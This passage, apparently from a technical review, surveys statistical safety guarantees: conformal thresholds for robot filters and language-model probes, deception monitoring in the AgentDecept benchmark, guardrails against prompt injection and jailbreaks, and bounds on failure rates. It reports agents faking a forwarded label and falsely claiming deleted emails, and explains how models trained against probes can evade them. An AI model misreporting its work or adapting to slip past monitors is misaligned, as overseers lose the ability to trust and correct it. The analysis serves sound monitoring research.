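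- *A classifier on the planner's latent.* The world model trains without safety labels, and a classifier learns from the labels afterwards. Kim and colleagues' filters work this way. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, use a variant that lets a user show the robot an image of what to avoid.
- *Joint training.* The safety labels also help to train the world model, so the planner and the filter share a latent that should reflect both.
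- *A separate safety encoder.* A second, smaller encoder trains on the safety labels alone, and only the filter uses it.

Mootz and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze, with a randomly placed block that was visible only through the camera. A small classifier gave every action a danger score, and if the filter refused an action, the ball braked. To set the threshold, they took one hazard from each of 598 recorded runs and used the 11th lowest score, so that a new hazard would pass at most 2 per cent of the time. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that were identical except for the position of the block, which made the same action safe in one scene and a hazard in the other.

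| | Planner's latent | Joint training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| **Safe actions refused** | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| **Goals reached** | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs that hit a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
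| Runs that hit the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Calibration brought missed alarms to about 2 per cent with every encoder, however poor. The number of false alarms at this rate depended on the representation, and the separate encoder roughly halved them. With its filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter. Without a filter, 37 per cent of runs hit a wall and 11 per cent hit the block.

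But calibration controls the rate of missed alarms only on average. Hazards due to the block were a minority, so the filter on the planner's latent could meet its 2 per cent target while accepting 15 per cent of these hazards. The filter treated both scenes the same way in all 600 scene pairs, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder kept almost no information about it.

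The theorem also limits the trained filters less than the overlap figures suggest. The filter on the planner's latent refused 30 per cent of safe actions rather than 96 per cent, because its classifier can make different decisions within a cell. The strict limit applies only where a safe situation and a hazard have the same latent, as they very nearly do in the scene pairs. The same type of classifier still refused 26 per cent of safe actions when it received the full true state, more than it refused with the separate encoder. Some of that encoder's advantage must therefore come from presenting the information in a form that a small classifier can use.

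Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, so the 2 per cent guarantee doesn't cover the actions a planner chooses. This may be why the filter with the separate encoder let more runs hit a wall than the other two did, although those two also prevented collisions by often stopping the ball altogether. In these runs, the separate encoder used a different classifier from the one that produced its 16 per cent refusal rate. The results come from one maze and one world model.

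A separate encoder can recover only what the observations contain. It worked in the maze because the camera images showed the block. It would not have helped the robot with the rice bottle. That robot needed another sensor because its camera images were the same whether the bottle was full or empty.

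## Language models: probes with calibrated thresholds

Unlike the robot with the rice bottle, which could not see what it needed to know, a developer with full access to a language model can read every number the network computes. But the developer lacks a rule that connects those numbers to a property such as "this answer is wrong" or "this report is meant to mislead". A linear probe is the simplest way to try to learn such a rule.

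### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer produces a vector of activations, h. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, read the last layer of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, where h contains 3,584 numbers. Their probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

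f(h) = θ·h + b

To find the weights θ and the constant b, they collected the model's answers to N questions and gave each answer a label y, which is +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. They then minimised

(1/N)·Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ·f(hᵢ))) + (λ/2)·‖θ‖²

The first part is large when scores and labels have opposite signs. The second part penalises large weights, which would let the probe fit chance patterns in the training answers. This is ordinary logistic regression, and 1/(1 + exp(−f)) converts the score into a probability. The language model doesn't change, and the probe adds almost no computation to running it.

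The probability is a point estimate, and training doesn't ensure that answers with a probability of 0.9 are correct 90 per cent of the time on new questions. A conformal threshold does limit an error rate, however poor the probe is, provided that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. This follows from the same counting argument that gave a bound on camera errors.

### Calibrating on harmless or harmful cases

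Suppose a higher score means a more suspicious case, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The cases the developer uses to calibrate the threshold determine which kind of error the calibration limits.

The monitor computes p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score)/(n + 1), where n is the number of harmless calibration cases, and raises an alarm if p is at most α. A new harmless case then triggers an alarm with probability at most α. With 99 calibration cases and α = 1 per cent, the monitor raises an alarm only if the new score is higher than all 99 calibration scores.

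With m *harmful* cases, the developer sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of their scores, where k is α(m + 1) rounded down. A new harmful case scores below this threshold, and so goes undetected, with probability at most α.

Neither method limits the other error. For example, suppose that harmless scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and harmful scores one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With plenty of calibration data and α = 1 per cent, the results are:

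| Calibration cases | Threshold | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 2.33 | 1% | 63% |
| Harmful only | −0.33 | 63% | 1% |

If the harmful scores later fall and centre on 1, the threshold set on harmless cases still gives a false alarm rate of 1 per cent but misses 91 per cent of the harmful cases.

A developer with both kinds of data can use both thresholds. The monitor reports "safe" below −0.33, "unsafe" above 2.33 and "undecided" in between. This is a statistical envelope for a yes-or-no state, and it keeps both error rates at 1 per cent. But 62 per cent of cases are "undecided", and only a better probe can reduce that share.

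Classifiers that give a score in text instead of through a probe show the same pattern. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, calibrated three email filters on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a 1 per cent limit on false alarms:

| Model that scores the email | False alarms | Phishing and spam caught |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 0.8% | 87.5% |
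| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.1% | 56.4% |

All three filters have the same guarantee, but GPT-4o misses almost half of the bad emails. It gave only ten different scores, so the threshold couldn't be set close to the limit. Averaging three runs gave more distinct scores and raised its detection rate to 73.2 per cent.

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) limit the rate of missed attacks instead. Their guardrail is a language model that answers only "block" or "allow", so there is no score to threshold, and they certify its written instructions. For each candidate set of instructions, they count how many held-out attacks the guardrail misses and compute an upper confidence limit on the true miss rate. They accept the instructions only if this limit is below the target. They use harmless inputs to help choose among the accepted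 candidates, but not to compute the certificate.

In every prompt-injection test that produced a certified candidate, the miss rate on new attacks stayed within the target of 10, 20 or 30 per cent. The trade-off was more false alarms. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and attacks hidden in documents, an adaptive search for instructions blocked 42 per cent of harmless inputs at the 10 per cent target and 14 per cent at the 30 per cent target. A simpler search over 20 fixed candidates blocked only 16 per cent at the 10 per cent target, but it found no candidate it could certify in 4 of the 12 settings.

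### Predicting a model's own answer

Probes are easiest to test when the hidden state soon becomes visible. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to predict what a model would do, before it had written any tokens. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to explain its reasoning and then choose an answer. The probe used the activations from layer 18 of 32 at the last token of the question. If the probe was confident, they accepted its prediction and skipped the explanation. Otherwise the model continued as normal.

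On 27 text-classification datasets, this cut computation by 65 per cent on average and never reduced accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points. Other probes predicted whether the model would comply or decline to answer. They gave confident predictions in 15 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, and more than 90 per cent of those predictions were right. However, probes could not predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong. Ashok and May's explanation is that a model that lacks the right answer has no internal record of its mistake.

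The paper presents its threshold as conformal, but it uses a weaker rule, which takes the lowest confidence level at which the probe was right at least 90 per cent of the time on validation data. Because the level was chosen for its good result on those data, accuracy on new cases may be lower. When the probe was trained and calibrated on other datasets, its accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points.

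A proper guarantee on the errors among confident answers has to account for the choice of threshold, and this takes more data. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) applies such a guarantee to the confidence that 11 small models state in words. With 200 calibration questions per task, only 3 of 22 combinations of model and task qualified for an error limit of 20 per cent. None qualified for 10 per cent, although one of the models was wrong on only 8 per cent of its test questions. Some combinations failed to qualify even though their error rates were within the limit, which a larger calibration set might have avoided.

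### Truth probes on unfamiliar tasks

Azizian and colleagues tested whether a probe for correct answers works on tasks it has not seen. They used seven datasets on subjects including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. They trained and calibrated the probe on six and tested it on the seventh, aiming for a monitor that accepts at most 30 per cent of wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer is a missed alarm, and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm.

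| Threshold | Wrong answers endorsed (mean) | Wrong answers endorsed (80th percentile) | Correct answers not endorsed (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 48% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 44% |
| Conformal, designed for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 76% |

The ordinary conformal threshold reduced both errors on average. On a single task, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, so calibration must have raised the threshold on some tasks and lowered it on others. The average missed-alarm rate of 25 per cent is within the target, but in about a fifth of the tests the monitor accepted at least 47 per cent of wrong answers. Calibration on six tasks gives no guarantee for a seventh that isn't exchangeable with them. The multi-task version kept missed alarms well below the target but rejected three quarters of the correct answers.

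Much of the problem comes from the probes. Two probes that rely on the same signal should have weights that point in similar directions, but Azizian and colleagues found that most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Pairs with more similar directions transferred better. More complex probes did not close the gap. If a probe ranks the answers to a new task badly, a stricter threshold can't fix the ranking and can only make the monitor accept fewer answers.

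### False reports by agents

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on something closer to deception. Its benchmark gives AI agents 477 everyday tasks in simulated applications and puts them under pressure. In one task, an agent must forward a return label for a cabinet, but the attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file under the original name, sent it, and reported that it had forwarded the printable label. The share of runs that an automated judge classified as deceptive ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 25 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

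The probes read layer 27 of a different, open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while it processed transcripts of the agents' runs. Each run's score is the highest score of any token the agent wrote. On runs by Gemini models, the probe for explicit false claims had a ranking score of 0.979, which is the probability that a random falsifying run scores higher than a random run without falsification. This looks excellent, but detection was much poorer when few false alarms were allowed:

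| False alarms per neutral turn | Falsifying runs caught | Runs with any kind of deception caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 7 of 39 (17.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 14 of 39 (35.9%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 29 of 39 (74.4%) |

A ranking score averages over all thresholds, most of which would raise far too many alarms to be usable. The sample is also small. With 21 of 37 cases caught, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 41 to 71 per cent.

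Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms per turn but detections per run, so the columns aren't directly comparable. An average run has 16 turns, so a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent per turn could in principle affect up to 32 per cent of honest runs. The ranking score suggests a much lower figure, assuming that it compares whole runs. If a monitor misses 43.2 per cent of falsifying runs and flags a share F of honest runs, its ranking score can't exceed 1 − 0.432·F, so a score of 0.979 limits F to about 5 per cent. Even so, if F were 5 per cent and 2 per cent of runs contained a falsification, only about one flagged run in five would contain a falsification.

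An overseer who is more worried about missed alarms than false ones could calibrate on the falsifying runs instead. Setting the threshold at the lowest of the 37 scores would limit the chance of missing a new falsifying run to 1 in 38, or 2.6 per cent, provided that the new run is exchangeable with these 37. The false alarm rate would be at most 5 per cent per turn (last row of the table).

### Coverage after a shift

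Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured how a change in prompts affects conformal coverage. Leong used four classifiers that label prompts as harmful or harmless, with a target coverage of 90 per cent. The conformal set for each prompt contains every label that the threshold doesn't rule out. Leong calibrated on harmless prompts, then tested on harmful prompts that another model had rephrased and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training.

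The standard fix is to reweight the calibration cases. Each case's weight is how common such prompts are now divided by how common they were during calibration. Leong estimated these weights by training a second classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from current ones using their activations.

| Classifier | Harmless prompts | Rephrased harmful prompts | The same, reweighted | Jailbreaks | The same, reweighted |
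|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 54% | 56% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 69% | 76.5% |

Coverage fell as low as 17.5 per cent, and reweighting helped substantially only with DeBERTa. For the other three, the second classifier separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration prompt the same minimum weight and reweighting changed almost nothing. This failure is easy to overlook because equal weights put the effective sample size, a common check, at its maximum, which was 300 here. Compressing the activations to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised coverage on jailbreaks to 88.5 per cent for Llama Guard and 89.5 per cent for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights became equal again. Leong did not measure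 how compression affected coverage for rephrased prompts.

The calibration prompts were all harmless and the later ones all harmful, so part of the drop comes from the change of class, and the figures do not isolate the effect of new wording. Average coverage can also hide a failure like this. If 1 per cent of Llama Guard's traffic consisted of these rephrased prompts and the rest was harmless, overall coverage would fall only from 89 to 88.3 per cent, while coverage of the harmful prompts would be 17.5 per cent.

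The damage may be smaller than it appears in the table. A set that misses the correct label can be empty, and the system then abstains instead of passing the prompt. Leong did not measure how often this happened. The model that rephrased the prompts also refused in roughly 14 to 20 per cent of the reviewed examples, and those refusals stayed in the data labelled "harmful".

Reweighting works better on multiple-choice questions. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With ordinary conformal prediction, several models had coverage below the 90 per cent target on more than half of the pairs. Reweighting raised every model's median coverage and helped most where the shortfall was greatest, but it also made the prediction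 sets larger. The guaranteed coverage is 90 per cent minus a term for how much the scores differ between the two subjects, which can't be calculated without the correct answers for the new subject. The method also needs a batch of prompts from the new subject, but not their answers.

In *CoFact*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues update the weights continuously as new prompts arrive. They prove a bound on the gap between the actual and target rates of false statements, and this bound shrinks to zero as the number of rounds and calibration cases grows. They also report better results than existing methods on three datasets, one built from real users' prompts. Such a guarantee is most useful in a long deployment and gives less protection just after a sudden change.

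Updating the threshold after each mistake, as Cao and Bansal's robot filter does, controls the long-run error rate without any weights. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) combine such an update with weights based on prompt similarity. They prove that the long-run guarantee holds for any weights, so a good average error rate is not evidence that the weights help. In their experiments, the weights gave no consistent advantage over an update with a well-chosen window of recent cases.

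The update requires feedback after each decision on whether that decision was a mistake. This is realistic for a multiple-choice answer that someone later marks, but much less so for deception, because no one corrects a successful deception.

### Uncertain labels

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage of the label in the data, which may differ from the state the overseer cares about. In AgentDecept, the labels come from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which judged each run three times against a record of what the agent had seen and done. Zhang and colleagues say that these labels concern misleading reports, not the agent's intent. The probes are further removed from intent because they read GLM's activations while it processes another model's text. They can detect signs of a false report in the transcript, but not what the original agent represented internally when writing it.

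Labelling deceptive cases as honest can weaken a guarantee against missed alarms more than the reverse error does. Suppose the monitor misses at most 5 per cent of the cases that the judge labels deceptive, and that only 80 per cent of those labels are right. The miss rate among the truly deceptive cases with that label is then at most 0.05/0.8, or 6.25 per cent, which is a modest loss. But deceptive cases that the judge labels honest, which are likely to be the subtlest, never enter the harmful calibration set, so the guarantee doesn't limit how many of them the monitor misses.

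Better labels would require an independent way to establish what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that models trained to lie held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A probe calibrated on such models could have excellent coverage of the label "lie" while detecting only a trained behavior.

### Models that adapt to the monitor

Using a probe to monitor a language model can change the model, whereas a car's perception monitor has no effect on fog. If developers train the model in a way that rewards it for avoiding alarms, training can reduce the harmful behaviour, or it can leave the behaviour in place and change the activations that the probe reads. New harmful cases are then no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

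When a process selects for cases the probe misses, the guarantee against false alarms can still hold, because it depends only on harmless cases, but the guarantee against missed alarms does not. As with the camera, a developer can allow for a shift only by assuming a limit on its size, and there is no good reason to assume that the shift from this selection is small.

Jawad and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers from their certificate for this reason, but they did test attackers who could try up to 100 variations of each attack. Instructions from ordinary optimisers eventually let through up to 80 per cent of the attacks, while those certified at 10 per cent never let through more than 7 per cent. This is encouraging evidence of robustness, although the certified instructions also blocked 42 per cent of harmless inputs.

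Developers can reduce the problem by keeping the probe's output out of training and by recalibrating after every change to the model. But recalibrating to limit missed alarms requires new harmful cases from the changed model, and these are harder to find once the model has adapted.

### Envelopes for beliefs and intentions

For a yes-or-no state, the envelope {yes, no} is always sound, but it is useless because it rules nothing out. Soundly ruling out one value requires an assumption that connects the state to something measurable. For the water tank, the assumption was that the sensor was never wrong by more than 0.5 metres, and an engineer could test this against a second gauge. There is no comparable independent measurement of a belief. An engineer could use interval arithmetic to compute sound bounds on a network's activations, but these would bound a belief only if someone had first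 defined belief as a function of the activations, and more precise measurement wouldn't supply that definition.

Some narrower claims can be sound. *Telling FIBS* attributes a belief to a model on the ground that the model could not have done so well in training without internalising a fact. If that is true, the model has certainly learned the fact. But we can't infer that the model is relying on the fact in a particular conversation, and we can infer even less about why it gives a particular answer.

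A false report is easier to establish than a belief or an intention. In one AgentDecept run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. If the execution log is complete, comparing the report with the log proves the report false, without a probe or a calibration set. But the comparison doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive the user. The agent that replaced the return label with its own text file may have been hiding a failure or making a clumsy attempt to help, and nobody has stated an assumption under which its activations would rule out either explanation.

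## How often a language model fails: proof, sampling and heuristic estimates

An overseer who cannot tell whether one answer is deceptive can still ask how often a model gives harmful answers. A language model picks each token at random, using probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce a thousand refusals and then a harmful reply. The hidden state here is p, the probability of a harmful output. The model's weights, the prompt, the sampling settings and the definition of harm fix p exactly, but nobody can calculate it by checking every possible output, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁶⁴⁰ answers of 128 tokens.

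### Counting failures

The obvious method is to generate n answers, count the harmful ones, and work out which values of p are consistent with that count. The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which dates from 1934, does this without approximation. At a confidence level of 1 − α, its upper limit is the failure rate at which a count this low or lower would have probability α/2. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count this high or higher would have probability α/2. If there are no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is

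1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

With 1,000 answers and 99 per cent confidence, this is 1 − 0.005^(1/1000), or 0.53 per cent.

| Failures in 1,000 answers | 99 per cent interval for p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.53% |
| 1 | 0.0005% to 0.74% |
| 4 | 0.07% to 1.25% |

The interval has correct coverage however complicated the model is, provided that the answers are independent and come from the same distribution as those in use. But if no failures are seen, the upper limit falls only in inverse proportion to the number of answers tested. It takes about 5.3 million answers without a failure to bring the upper limit on p below one in a million. A model with a failure rate of one in a million would pass a 1,000-answer test 99.9 per cent of the time. If it answered 100 million prompts a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

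The lower limit is even less informative, because it stays at zero until the first failure appears. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows this with one prompt at two temperatures, which control how random the choice of tokens is. The samples contained no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0, and the interval jumped each time one appeared.

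### A sound lower bound on harm

Sampling does not use the probabilities that the model computes for every token it might produce, which a developer can read directly. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the exact probability of that answer. Because different answers are mutually exclusive, the probabilities of any harmful answers found so far add up to at most p. Nazeri and colleagues use this sum as a lower bound on p. The bound is guaranteed, so it needs no confidence level, and further searching can only raise it.

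Suppose a model begins its reply with "Sure" once in 10,000 times, and then continues harmfully 2 per cent of the time. That branch alone adds 0.0001 × 0.02, or two in a million, to the probability of a harmful reply. The developer doesn't have to follow the reply to its end, because Nazeri and colleagues define harm so that nothing later in an answer can undo it. A thousand samples would include no harmful replies from this branch 99.8 per cent of the time.

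The hard part is finding harmful answers that are likely enough to matter. The search gives priority to probable continuations and uses the model's internal activations to predict which ones will become harmful. If those predictions are wrong, the bound is smaller but still valid, whereas a probe's alarm depends on reading the activations correctly.

Nazeri and colleagues report results for two models, at several temperatures for each request and with a budget of only 1,000 tokens per test. Ordinary sampling with the same budget never found a harmful answer.

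| Model and subject of the request | Sound lower bound on p | Upper limit from sampling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 0 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 25–28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4–5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, hacking Wi-Fi | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, robbing a bank | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9–12% |

The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens is a tiny budget. By the formula above, these upper limits correspond to samples of 11 to 95 complete answers. A larger sample would lower them quickly at first, but for Phi-4 the two limits are about 13 orders of magnitude apart even in the best case.

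An overseer can use a lower bound on the failure rate to reject a model but not to approve one. If the tolerable rate for the bank-robbery request is one in ten million, a bound of 1.3 in a million is enough to reject the model. A bound of zero doesn't show that the model meets that limit, because the search may have missed the harmful answers. For the same reason, a higher bound doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous model. In the Wi-Fi test, one bound fell by a factor of about 19 when the temperature rose from 0.6 to 0.8, which may only mean that the search happened to miss more of the harmful answers.

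Nazeri and colleagues say that the model cannot be certified as safe because they found harmful answers, but this follows only if the standard is zero harmful answers. A rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ means about one harmful answer in 30 trillion, and few overseers would reject a model for that if they knew it was the true rate.

The bound's usefulness also depends on how harm is defined. In the first three tests, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any term from a short list. One answer counted this way named a common network-analysis package and warned that hacking is illegal. The sum is a sound bound on how often listed terms appear, but not on how often the model helps someone do harm.

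### Time to failure and longer conversations

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on how many answers a model gives to a prompt before one is unsafe. A high bound can be evidence that the model is safe on that prompt. If each answer independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the first 100 answers are all safe.

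Many prompts produce nothing unsafe in any practical number of tries, so the developer learns only that the time to failure is longer than the test. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study, and survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with it. Davidov and colleagues combine survival analysis with conformal calibration to get a lower bound on each prompt's time to failure, and they divide the sampling budget so as to waste fewer samples.

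At 90 per cent coverage, one prompt in ten could produce an unsafe answer sooner than its lower bound on time to failure, even when that bound is long, and an attacker would look for those prompts.

Attackers can also spread an attack over several messages. If a model stays safe on any turn with probability at least 0.95, whatever the attacker does, then it stays safe for ten turns with probability at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and for 50 turns with probability at least 0.08. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to slow the decline of this bound with two assumptions in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. The first is that conversations fall into a few clusters, which a developer can certify separately. The second, *safety persistence*, is that on every turn, with probability at least β, the conversation stays safe and keeps most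 of its distance from the unsafe region.

Their certificates cover an attacker who changes at most five characters in each message. They also tested Crescendo attacks, which move gradually from harmless requests to harmful ones.

| Model | Certified safety, 5 turns | Observed under Crescendo, 5 turns | Certified safety, 10 turns | Observed under Crescendo, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 78% | 0.32 | 62% |
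| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 74% | 0.28 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.44 | 65% | 0.22 | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40 | 62% | 0.18 | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.36 | 55% | 0.13 | 38% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.28 | 46% | 0.08 | 30% |

Even under the best certificate, up to 45 per cent of five-turn conversations could become harmful. The observed rates are all higher than the certified ones, but this is weak evidence about the guarantee because a Crescendo attack changes far more than five characters.

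The word "certified" is also too strong. The theorems require the worst case over every safe state of a conversation, but Liu and colleagues estimate it from 100 samples per cluster, and the clusters come from safe conversations, which may look nothing like an attack. The persistence argument is also flawed. They say it improves on simple multiplication whenever β is larger than the worst-case chance of staying safe on a single turn. Their definitions make this impossible, because staying safe and keeping a distance is never more likely than staying safe. They report a β of 0.79 and a worst-case single-turn chance of 0.78 for Llama 2, but sampling error could easily produce that gap.

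### Proofs about a small transformer

A proof about a network's weights could rule out rare failures, which sampling can't do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. With only 16.8 million possible inputs, they could check every one and compare the bound from any shorter proof with the true accuracy. They trained 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds, which were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

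They first worked out how the networks solve the task. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down, then copies whatever it attends to. They used this to write 102 proof strategies. One important step shows that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must be right on the others too, which leaves far fewer cases to check. Shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume the worst case for the remainder.

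| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Proved limit on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2 million | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| Crudest approximations | 2–4 million | 0.0003% | almost 100% |

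Every limit in the table is sound, but only the longest proof gives one close to the true failure rate. Sampling gives a tighter limit than the shorter proofs here. These networks would fail on about one in 1,000 random inputs, and a sample with that result gives an upper limit of 0.74 per cent at 99 per cent confidence.

Like interval arithmetic, these proofs give loose bounds when they separately bound parts of a calculation that share a variable. Gross and colleagues reduce this looseness by moving the average effect of the shared variable into one of the parts before taking the worst case of each. This doubles the proved accuracy without extra computation.

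They had no such remedy for errors without a pattern. When they approximated each of four matrices in the attention calculation, the individual errors were small, but the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof worthless. For example, if 1,000 unrelated errors are each +0.01 or −0.01, their total is typically about 0.3, but a proof without information about how they combine has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, proofs will get looser as networks get deeper, even if researchers understand the main mechanism well.

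### Best guesses instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that helped to fund the work on compact proofs, concluded that proof is the wrong goal for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with its behaviour. Proving that no hidden pattern exists is hard. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, though mathematicians expect it to be true.

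Their alternative is to assume there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and to compute a best guess from that. For π, the guess is one tenth. They call such an argument a *heuristic explanation*, and anyone who finds more structure can revise it. For the network that picks the largest number, a heuristic explanation can roughly follow the 95.3 per cent proof but estimate the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting estimate is much closer to the true accuracy.

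A heuristic estimate replaces a guaranteed bound with a single number, and the two can differ by many orders of magnitude. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe's probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples, whereas about three million are enough for a rough estimate of the three separate probabilities. But if one undiscovered cause triggers all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. In the paper's example, the analyst has established independence by studying the network, but an analyst who only assumed it would get the same estimate.

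### Surprise accounting

An overseer therefore needs a way to judge whether an explanation has left structure out. *Surprise accounting* measures this in bits, where an event of probability q has a surprise of log₂(1/q). It adds the surprise of the explanation itself (roughly, how many free choices it contains) to the surprise that remains once the explanation is known, and a lower total means a better explanation.

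The Center's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE in all 256 possible cases.

| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
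| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Each row includes the observations in the rows above it. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so noticing the OR gate leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits, to explain. The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total by itself. Combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite outputs. One half must therefore always output TRUE, so nothing remains to explain. In this example, the best explanation is also a proof, but the method doesn't require that.

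The totals can also help researchers decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. If an explanation's total surprise matches the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better one. This is easy to check for the circuit because its designer knows how it was built. Checking it for a trained network would require keeping track of the selection during training, which is why the Center expects to build explanations alongside training.

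### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, the Center has judged its methods against random sampling. Its *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture about any network M with weights θ. The network takes a context c and a random input x, and the task is to estimate its average output over x. The conjecture states that there is an estimator for each architecture, and a short explanation for each set of weights, such that for every tolerance ε:

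1. the estimator takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times;
2. its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve;
3. the estimator is *mechanistic*.

The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and no human needs to understand it. The context is there so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

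"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, it means that the estimator deduces the network's average output from the network's structure and doesn't extrapolate from examples. Suppose the known structure suggests an average of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would use 1 for those 100 inputs and keep assuming an average of 0 for the rest until there was an explanation for why the 100 should be typical.

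An estimator that only matched sampling would not be enough to find rare failures. If the failure probability p is one in a billion and the budget n is a million runs, sampling has a typical error of √(p/n), or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 30 times larger than p. The Center hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

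Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how this would work in practice. Software would monitor training, detect structure as it forms, and pass it to the estimator. The estimator would use that structure to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure over a given distribution of inputs. Training would then reduce that probability, even if nobody had seen a catastrophic output.

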